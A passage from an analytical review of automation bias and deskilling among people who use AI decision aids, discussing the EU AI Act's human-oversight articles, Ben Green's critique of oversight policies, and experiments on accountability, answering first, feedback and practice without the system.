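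Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even if overriding it meant going to a supervisor. Their decisions had changed markedly after the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. To tell wrong scores from right ones, they must have been relying on something besides the score. They had the caller's account and could open the original records, which were still correct. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, notes that workers often drew on their experience and outside information to investigate cases with low scores.

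This is good evidence that the workers still had independent judgment. It is also evidence that they were willing to use it, since asking a supervisor for approval takes effort and exposes the worker to criticism if a child is later hurt. Skitka's students had correct gauges in front of them too, but followed most of the monitor's wrong instructions. They may have done so partly because they were also tracking a target with a joystick, while listening to the caller was the workers' main task.

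De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task also matters. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle discover the right answer, and the opposite, excessive distrust of algorithms, in predictions about how people will behave. The hotline's scores predicted a child's future risk, so staff may already have been inclined to question them.

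Workers were less likely to follow wrong scores, but they may still have accepted most of them. For example, if they had overridden 20% of correct scores and 30% of wrong ones, the finding would still hold, even though they had accepted 70% of the wrong scores. The researchers also defined a wrong score as one that differed from what the model should have calculated, so a worker who overrode a wrong score might still have made the wrong decision about the child.

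The tool was also new, and its users had learned to work before it was introduced, unlike future call workers who have never taken a call without a score.

People may catch errors in one direction more readily than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that sometimes contained human mistakes. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh. At the hotline, the missing history probably made some families look safer than they were. Sending an investigator despite a low score is the cautious choice for the child, and workers may find it easier than closing a case with a high score.

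Of these workplaces, the hotline comes closest to making moral decisions. An investigation can protect a child, but it can also frighten a family that has done nothing wrong, and no database records how much risk justifies an investigation. The study shows that workers used facts the score had missed, but comparing scores can't show whether they weighed the family's interests against the child's as well as they did before they had the tool.

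### What remains after a system is withdrawn for good

Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that when an organisation abandons an AI system, its staff often cannot go back to working as they did before. They may keep the system's categories and thresholds as informal good practice, its classifications may remain in the records, and people may have lost knowledge or confidence they need to decide for themselves. For the last claim, Frimpong cites Bainbridge's argument about automation and a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, and warns that the organisation may be short of skilled staff.

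The argument is plausible, but Frimpong's two main examples include no measurements of anyone's judgment. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a tool that gave job applicants one to five stars. It learned from a decade of hiring decisions, which mostly favoured men, and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon dropped the project because it could not reliably correct the bias. Recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but had not relied on them alone. Frimpong states that no independently verified account shows how the tool affected their judgment afterwards.

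The other example is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the government resigned in January 2021. The official findings that Frimpong reports cover the harm to families and the slow payment of compensation, but not whether caseworkers could assess claims fairly after the authority stopped using the algorithm.

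Even in a careful inquiry, it would be hard to establish whether staff recover their judgment after a system is withdrawn. An organisation that drops a system after a scandal usually changes its rules, managers and targets at about the same time. If caseworkers then approve more claims, they may have recovered their judgment, or they may be afraid of another scandal. Similarly, a hospital that switched off a biased triage tool and retrained its staff in the same month could not tell which change had affected their decisions.

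### Outages, a temporary ban and four days without a chatbot

In May 2026, Marchi and Corbetta surveyed 118 lung specialists in ten countries for *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026). Of these doctors, 74% thought their institutions would be at risk if AI malfunctioned or became unavailable. In addition, 73% were concerned that routine AI use would erode their own skills, and 83% that it would stop trainees from developing theirs.

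These figures are evidence only of what the doctors fear. Most of the doctors worked in places that used little or no AI for the procedures in question, and nobody tested how well they performed. Marchi and Corbetta are clear about this, but they are less careful with the Polish colonoscopy study, which they call the first prospective demonstration of deskilling attributable to AI. Budzyń and colleagues, who conducted that study, describe it as retrospective and observational, and say only that AI might reduce detection. Citations like this can make a tentative finding seem established, which may then add to the fears that the next survey records.

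Evidence from outages in 2025 and 2026 seems almost entirely anecdotal. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT and other services unavailable. News reports described how much office workers had come to depend on these services. The reports show that people found the outage inconvenient, but not whether anyone made worse decisions than on a normal day, or than people who had never used ChatGPT.

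An unplanned outage would be a good opportunity to study how people make decisions without the aid. It starts for reasons unrelated to the patients on a ward or the claims in an office, so the hours before it make a fairly natural comparison. A deliberate suspension is harder to interpret because something has usually prompted it. For instance, when the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, the hospital was filling up with COVID-19 patients, which would have affected how quickly nurses recognised sepsis with or without alerts.

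For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked ten frequent chatbot users in South Korea to do without chatbots for four working days. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and an English teacher. Participants wrote a diary entry whenever they wanted to use a chatbot, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

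Much of what participants described concerned what they were willing to do without the chatbot. Some put tasks off until the four days were over or gave them up. One stopped polishing her English in emails to her professor. Several were reluctant to ask other people for help because they did not want to be a burden, though some who did ask found a person more useful than a chatbot. Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take, which suggests that they had not realised how much the chatbot had been doing.

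Others doubted their ability. The developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug", and one student said she would not have joined the study in a week when she had a programming assignment. But participants also reported that they understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and that the results felt more their own.

Oh and colleagues think the difficulties arose because people had organised their work around chatbots, rather than because they had lost skill. Either explanation could be true, because nobody assessed the work participants produced. Postponing a task for four days is also sensible for someone who knows when the chatbot will return.

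When Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, researchers examined the activity of Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that this earlier study found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of the users' work, but that less experienced users produced more and better work during the ban.

This result is encouraging for anyone worried about dependence, but ChatGPT had been out for only a few months when the ban began, so few programmers could have lost a skill by relying on it. Some may also have found ways around the block. The improvement among less experienced users suggests that the chatbot had been hindering them, perhaps by supplying code they did not understand. The study also covered only a short period and measured output, which is an imperfect guide to judgment because programmers who lose access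 to the chatbot can keep producing good code by choosing familiar tasks.

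## Oversight rules and measures to keep people able to decide

There is still little evidence from workplaces, but European lawmakers have already acted. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of many AI systems, and overseers must be able to overrule a system or stop it. It is much less clear that anyone has to make sure overseers could then do the work themselves. Researchers have tested a few measures that might help, mostly on students and volunteers.

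### What Article 14 requires

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They also include AI built into products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 14 covers human oversight. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, obliges the company that supplies a high-risk system (the provider) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must deliver it to the organisation that uses it (the deployer) in a way that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

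- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output, a tendency that the article names as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

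Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a false match in those settings can lead to detention.

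None of this applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If the system that scores the breathless patient counts as a high-risk medical device, the later date applies to it.

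### After the stop button

An industrial robot is in a "safe state" once its arm stops moving. When a doctor stops a decision aid, the software may be in a safe state, but the patient still can't breathe and somebody has to decide about antibiotics. Article 14 presupposes a person who can do that, yet the abilities it lists all concern the system and its output, not the task that remains when there is no output.

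The list also doesn't deal well with missing alerts, because a nurse who receives no alert has nothing to override, unlike a doctor who sees a wrong pneumonia score. The duty to enable monitoring for unexpected performance comes closest to covering this case, but the nurse must still know enough about the patient to realise that an alert should have appeared.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think using it as instructed may present a risk. A hospital could therefore have to withdraw a system at short notice, even if its staff have used it for years.

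A regulator could argue that "necessary competence" includes the ability to work without the system, because an overseer who is free not to use it in a particular case needs some other way to decide that case. But neither article requires a deployer to measure how well its staff work without the system, set a minimum standard for that work, or give them practice, so a hospital might satisfy an inspector just by teaching its doctors how to read the scores.

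Article 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires public bodies and some private companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight and what they will do if the risks occur. A benefits office could include a plan for working without the system, though the article does not require one. The office must also update the assessment when it considers that something has changed, but it will not know that its caseworkers' ability to decide without the system has changed if it never tests them.

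The Act separately requires organisations to support their staff's "AI literacy". AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the amendment kept this duty but clarified that organisations need not guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level. AI literacy would not be enough to keep people able to decide without the aid, because a doctor could understand exactly how a model arrives at a pneumonia score and still be unable to read the X-ray.

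Inspectors will have trouble checking even the existing duties. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the duty to enable awareness of this bias is hard to enforce, and that its focus on providers neglects design and context as causes. For example, a warning in the provider's manual will not help much if a hospital gives one nurse too many patients to watch.

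Unaided performance may be easier to inspect than awareness, at least for questions with a known answer. A hospital could give its doctors a set of old cases with the scores hidden, and repeat this each year with new cases of similar difficulty. Some professions already have similar rules outside the Act. Airline pilots, for example, must pass regular simulator checks.

### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

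Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, some insist that officials keep the discretion to override it, and some demand that human involvement be "meaningful". His argument is roughly this:

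1. The policies rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong and to correct it.
2. The evidence suggests that people do this poorly. They often follow wrong advice, and they often override advice that was right.
3. Oversight therefore leaves much of the harm in place.
4. Because a person is nominally in charge, a flawed system looks acceptable, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have had to defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can point to that person.

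Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using it. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal and could reject it.

Much of the evidence on automation bias supports the second step, but the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County is an exception. Call workers there were less likely to follow the tool's scores when the scores were wrong. They had other information, earlier experience and a way to override the tool, whereas Skitka's students and the overseers of the simulated drone had little time or attention. Defenders of oversight can reasonably reply that it works when people have time, independent information, skill and authority. Time may be the hardest of these to secure because organisations often buy these systems to save time.

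Green could accept all of this, because he asks agencies to show that their oversight works before they rely on it. The remaining dispute is over what to do when nobody has checked whether it works. A reviewer who catches one error in five is better than none if the agency would have used the system anyway, but does harm if the agency would have dropped the system without the reviewer's approval.

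His argument is also about catching a machine's mistakes, which is a different task from deciding without a machine. As Skitka's students showed, people can be poor at overseeing a task that they do well alone. His remedy also does not address outages, because even a rightly approved system will sometimes fail.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an accident in a highly automated system may take the blame even though they had little control over what happened. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the person's role is to protect the technology and the organisations behind it.

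One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but she argues that people focused on those errors even though years of automation had shaped what the pilots practised and how well they understood what the aircraft was doing.

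In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

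The operator chose to look at the phone, so some blame seems fair. But that doesn't reduce the blame Uber deserves for having someone sit alone in a car that nearly always drove itself, a job in which people predictably stop paying attention.

It seems unfair to blame a nurse for missing sepsis if no alert appeared, nothing else looked wrong and there was no time for another round of checks, because the nurse lacked the knowledge and causal power that Sterz and colleagues link to moral responsibility. A lapsed skill is more complicated, because a doctor who fails during an outage may have been unable to do better at the time. In such cases, philosophers often trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver who can't brake in time is still responsible because he chose to drink, and a doctor who kept turning down practice sessions is in a similar position. But if the hospital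 required AI on every case and offered no practice, most of the blame belongs to whoever arranged the work that way.

A person can be answerable for a decision without being to blame for it. The doctor who decides about the ventilator should be ready to explain the decision to the patient's family, even if the hospital prepared its doctors badly. People who expect to explain a decision may also take more care in making it.

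### Pilots and students who had to account for themselves

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested the effects of accountability on 25 professional pilots, who flew a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

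The researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the results, and they had not assigned anyone to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both check more and be more likely to report feeling accountable, without one causing the other.

Evidence from students shows more clearly that accountability can reduce errors. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer omission and commission errors. Pilots may have responded less because they are used to answering for what they do, so one more instruction added little.

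Accountability mainly makes people more willing to check. When they know they will have to explain their decisions, they put more effort into checking and so notice more. Accountability can't give them skills they lack, and it might backfire on a ward where staff expect to be punished for overriding the system but not for following it.

### Warnings, training and a second pair of eyes

Article 14 relies on people being aware of automation bias, but the mild warning Kunar and Watson gave their volunteers made little difference. Many overseers will probably get a similar warning in an induction course.

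Even when half of the images contained a cancer, the researchers' strong warning reduced misses when the mark was in the wrong place but not when there was no mark. The evidence for this improvement is weak, and some of the difference may arise because the researchers had told the comparison group to use the marks.

Skitka's training had a similar limit, since it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. It seems easier to teach people to doubt an aid's recommendations than to get them to look for problems the aid hasn't flagged.

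Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found the reverse among people who had seen an alarm system miss faults during training. The results are consistent if people learn to guard against the particular failure they have experienced. If so, showing nurses septic patients whom the system failed to flag would prepare them for missing alerts better than lecturing them on complacency. Their experiment was small, though, so this is only a promising guess.

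Adding a second person might also help people notice, although it did not help Skitka's students, perhaps because the co-pilots also had arithmetic to do. Kunar cites earlier work in which two people reading the same mammogram missed fewer cancers than one, whether they sat together or worked in separate rooms. Article 14's separate confirmation of biometric matches resembles reading mammograms separately, except that both people start from a match the machine has proposed.

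### Looking before the marks appear

A designer can change when people see the software's output instead of what they believe about the software. In the United States, regulators require radiologists to read a mammogram unaided before they see the software's marks. Some researchers worry that this order makes radiologists less careful in their first reading. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people searched less of the image when they knew that software would check it afterwards.

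Kunar tested the order of seeing the marks and answering with 20 volunteers who had no medical training. Each viewed 1,000 images with the marks visible from the start, and 1,000 where they answered before seeing the marks and then answered again. Answering first reduced the average share of cancers missed from 29% to 21%, with no increase in false alarms.

The benefit of answering first came from cancers where the software had marked the wrong place. When it had marked nothing, answering first made no significant difference. When it had marked the cancer correctly, people missed more cancers if they answered first (11% against 6%), perhaps because they had already committed to "no cancer" and discounted the mark.

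The overall improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The two averages seem to weight the three kinds of cancer image equally, although the software marked 60% of the cancers correctly. If so, counting every cancer once would reduce the gap to about three percentage points (roughly 17% versus 20%).

People may not have found the extra cancers, either. They only had to report whether a cancer was present, not where. Their second answers took about half a second, compared with a second and a quarter for the first, so they were hardly searching again. Kunar suspects that a misplaced mark persuaded some of them that they had overlooked something, so they changed their answer to "cancer". This would count as a success in the experiment, but in a clinic the doctor might examine the wrong spot when the woman came back for more tests.

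In another experiment, people gave their own answer first and could then choose whether to see the marks. They chose to see them for only 34% of the images. They missed more cancers than when the marks were always visible (32% versus 26%), but raised fewer false alarms.

Answering before seeing the software's advice is meant to help people notice what they might otherwise miss, but Kunar's results suggest that it helps little when the software fails to give an alert. It might do more to maintain their skill over the long term, because they practice unaided judgment on every case. That would address Bainbridge's complaint that operators who follow advice get no practice. Kunar did not test whether people who worked this way for months did better once the software was gone.

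### Feedback on how people use AI

*Designing Against Deskilling* reports an August 2026 experiment that did measure unaided performance. In it, 704 adults in the United Kingdom practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-problem test without help. Most practised with a chatbot that gave guidance by default and the full answer only when explicitly asked.

After each practice problem, some people got a short note that described how they had used the chatbot, explained what that meant for their own practice, and suggested something to watch for in the next problems. The note did not tell them to ask for less help. Another group earned more points for doing more of the work themselves. A correct answer earned ten points if they had asked for no more than guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. The points were not worth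 any money.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test problems solved without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

With the groups combined, people with feedback had about half the odds of asking for the answer to a problem and 1.5 times the odds of solving a test problem. They solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with 60% for people who had AI without feedback. The points had no significant effect on either measure.

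The results are less firm than the researchers' summary suggests. The researchers used one-sided tests because they had predicted the direction of each effect. In the more usual two-sided tests, both effects of feedback just miss statistical significance. Part of the improvement on the test also comes from the comparison with the points group, which did worst. People with ordinary AI did not do significantly worse on the test than people with no AI, so there was little harm for feedback to undo. Fewer than 40% of the people with ordinary AI ever asked it for a full answer.

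Feedback made people less likely to keep asking for answers. After asking for one, people with feedback asked for the next 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it. Feedback did not stop people from asking the first time, or make them better at predicting their own test scores. Perhaps the feedback notes prompted people at the right moment but taught them little about themselves.

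This kind of feedback is meant to support people's ability by making them more willing to do the work during practice. It has an advantage over a chatbot that refuses to give answers, because a doctor with a dying patient may need an answer immediately. It is unclear whether the feedback would change an experienced doctor's habits, since doctors would soon start dismissing a note that appeared after every patient.

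### Practising without the system

Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or get simulator practice if that is impossible. Scheduled work without AI and outage drills apply the same idea, but they are untested proposals.

Doctors at the Polish colonoscopy centres already worked some days without AI, and on those days they found fewer adenomas than before AI was introduced. This doesn't establish whether AI-free days help, because nobody compared these doctors with others who used AI every day and might have done even worse. Still, a few days without AI each week may not be enough to maintain doctors' skills, particularly if they get no feedback on what they miss.

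If an AI system improves care, patients seen on days without it get worse care so that their doctors can maintain their skills. Practicing on old cases avoids this problem and lets doctors find out immediately what they missed. Having doctors decide before they see the AI's score also avoids it.

An outage drill can show whether staff know where the paper forms are and can still diagnose pneumonia from an X-ray. Testing whether they would notice a missing alert would require hiding one without telling them, which would be reckless with a real patient but feasible with a simulated one. The hospital could also check whether doctors are willing to decide without the system by recording how long they wait for it to return before they prescribe.

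### Adapting the measures to moral decisions

None of the experiments on these measures involved a moral decision. They used flight events, plant faults, mammograms and fractions, where the researchers knew the right answer. Some of the measures work only when the right answer is known. A trainer can easily show nurses the septic patients that a system missed, but before showing doctors a case in which the system gave bad advice about a ventilator, the trainer would have to persuade them that the advice was bad.

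Feedback on how people use AI can be useful even when no one knows what the right decision was. For example, a hospital could tell a doctor that in eight of her last ten cases, she asked the system whether to ventilate before she had read what the patient wanted. Accountability could work the same way if senior colleagues asked doctors for their reasons as well as the outcome.

Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation seems a less promising defence against bad advice on moral questions than on mammograms, since many of the military cadets who decided first still changed their choice. It might still keep doctors in the habit of forming a view, especially if they had to write down whose wishes they had considered before they could see the recommendation. The record would then show whether anyone had asked about the patient's remark to the nurse.
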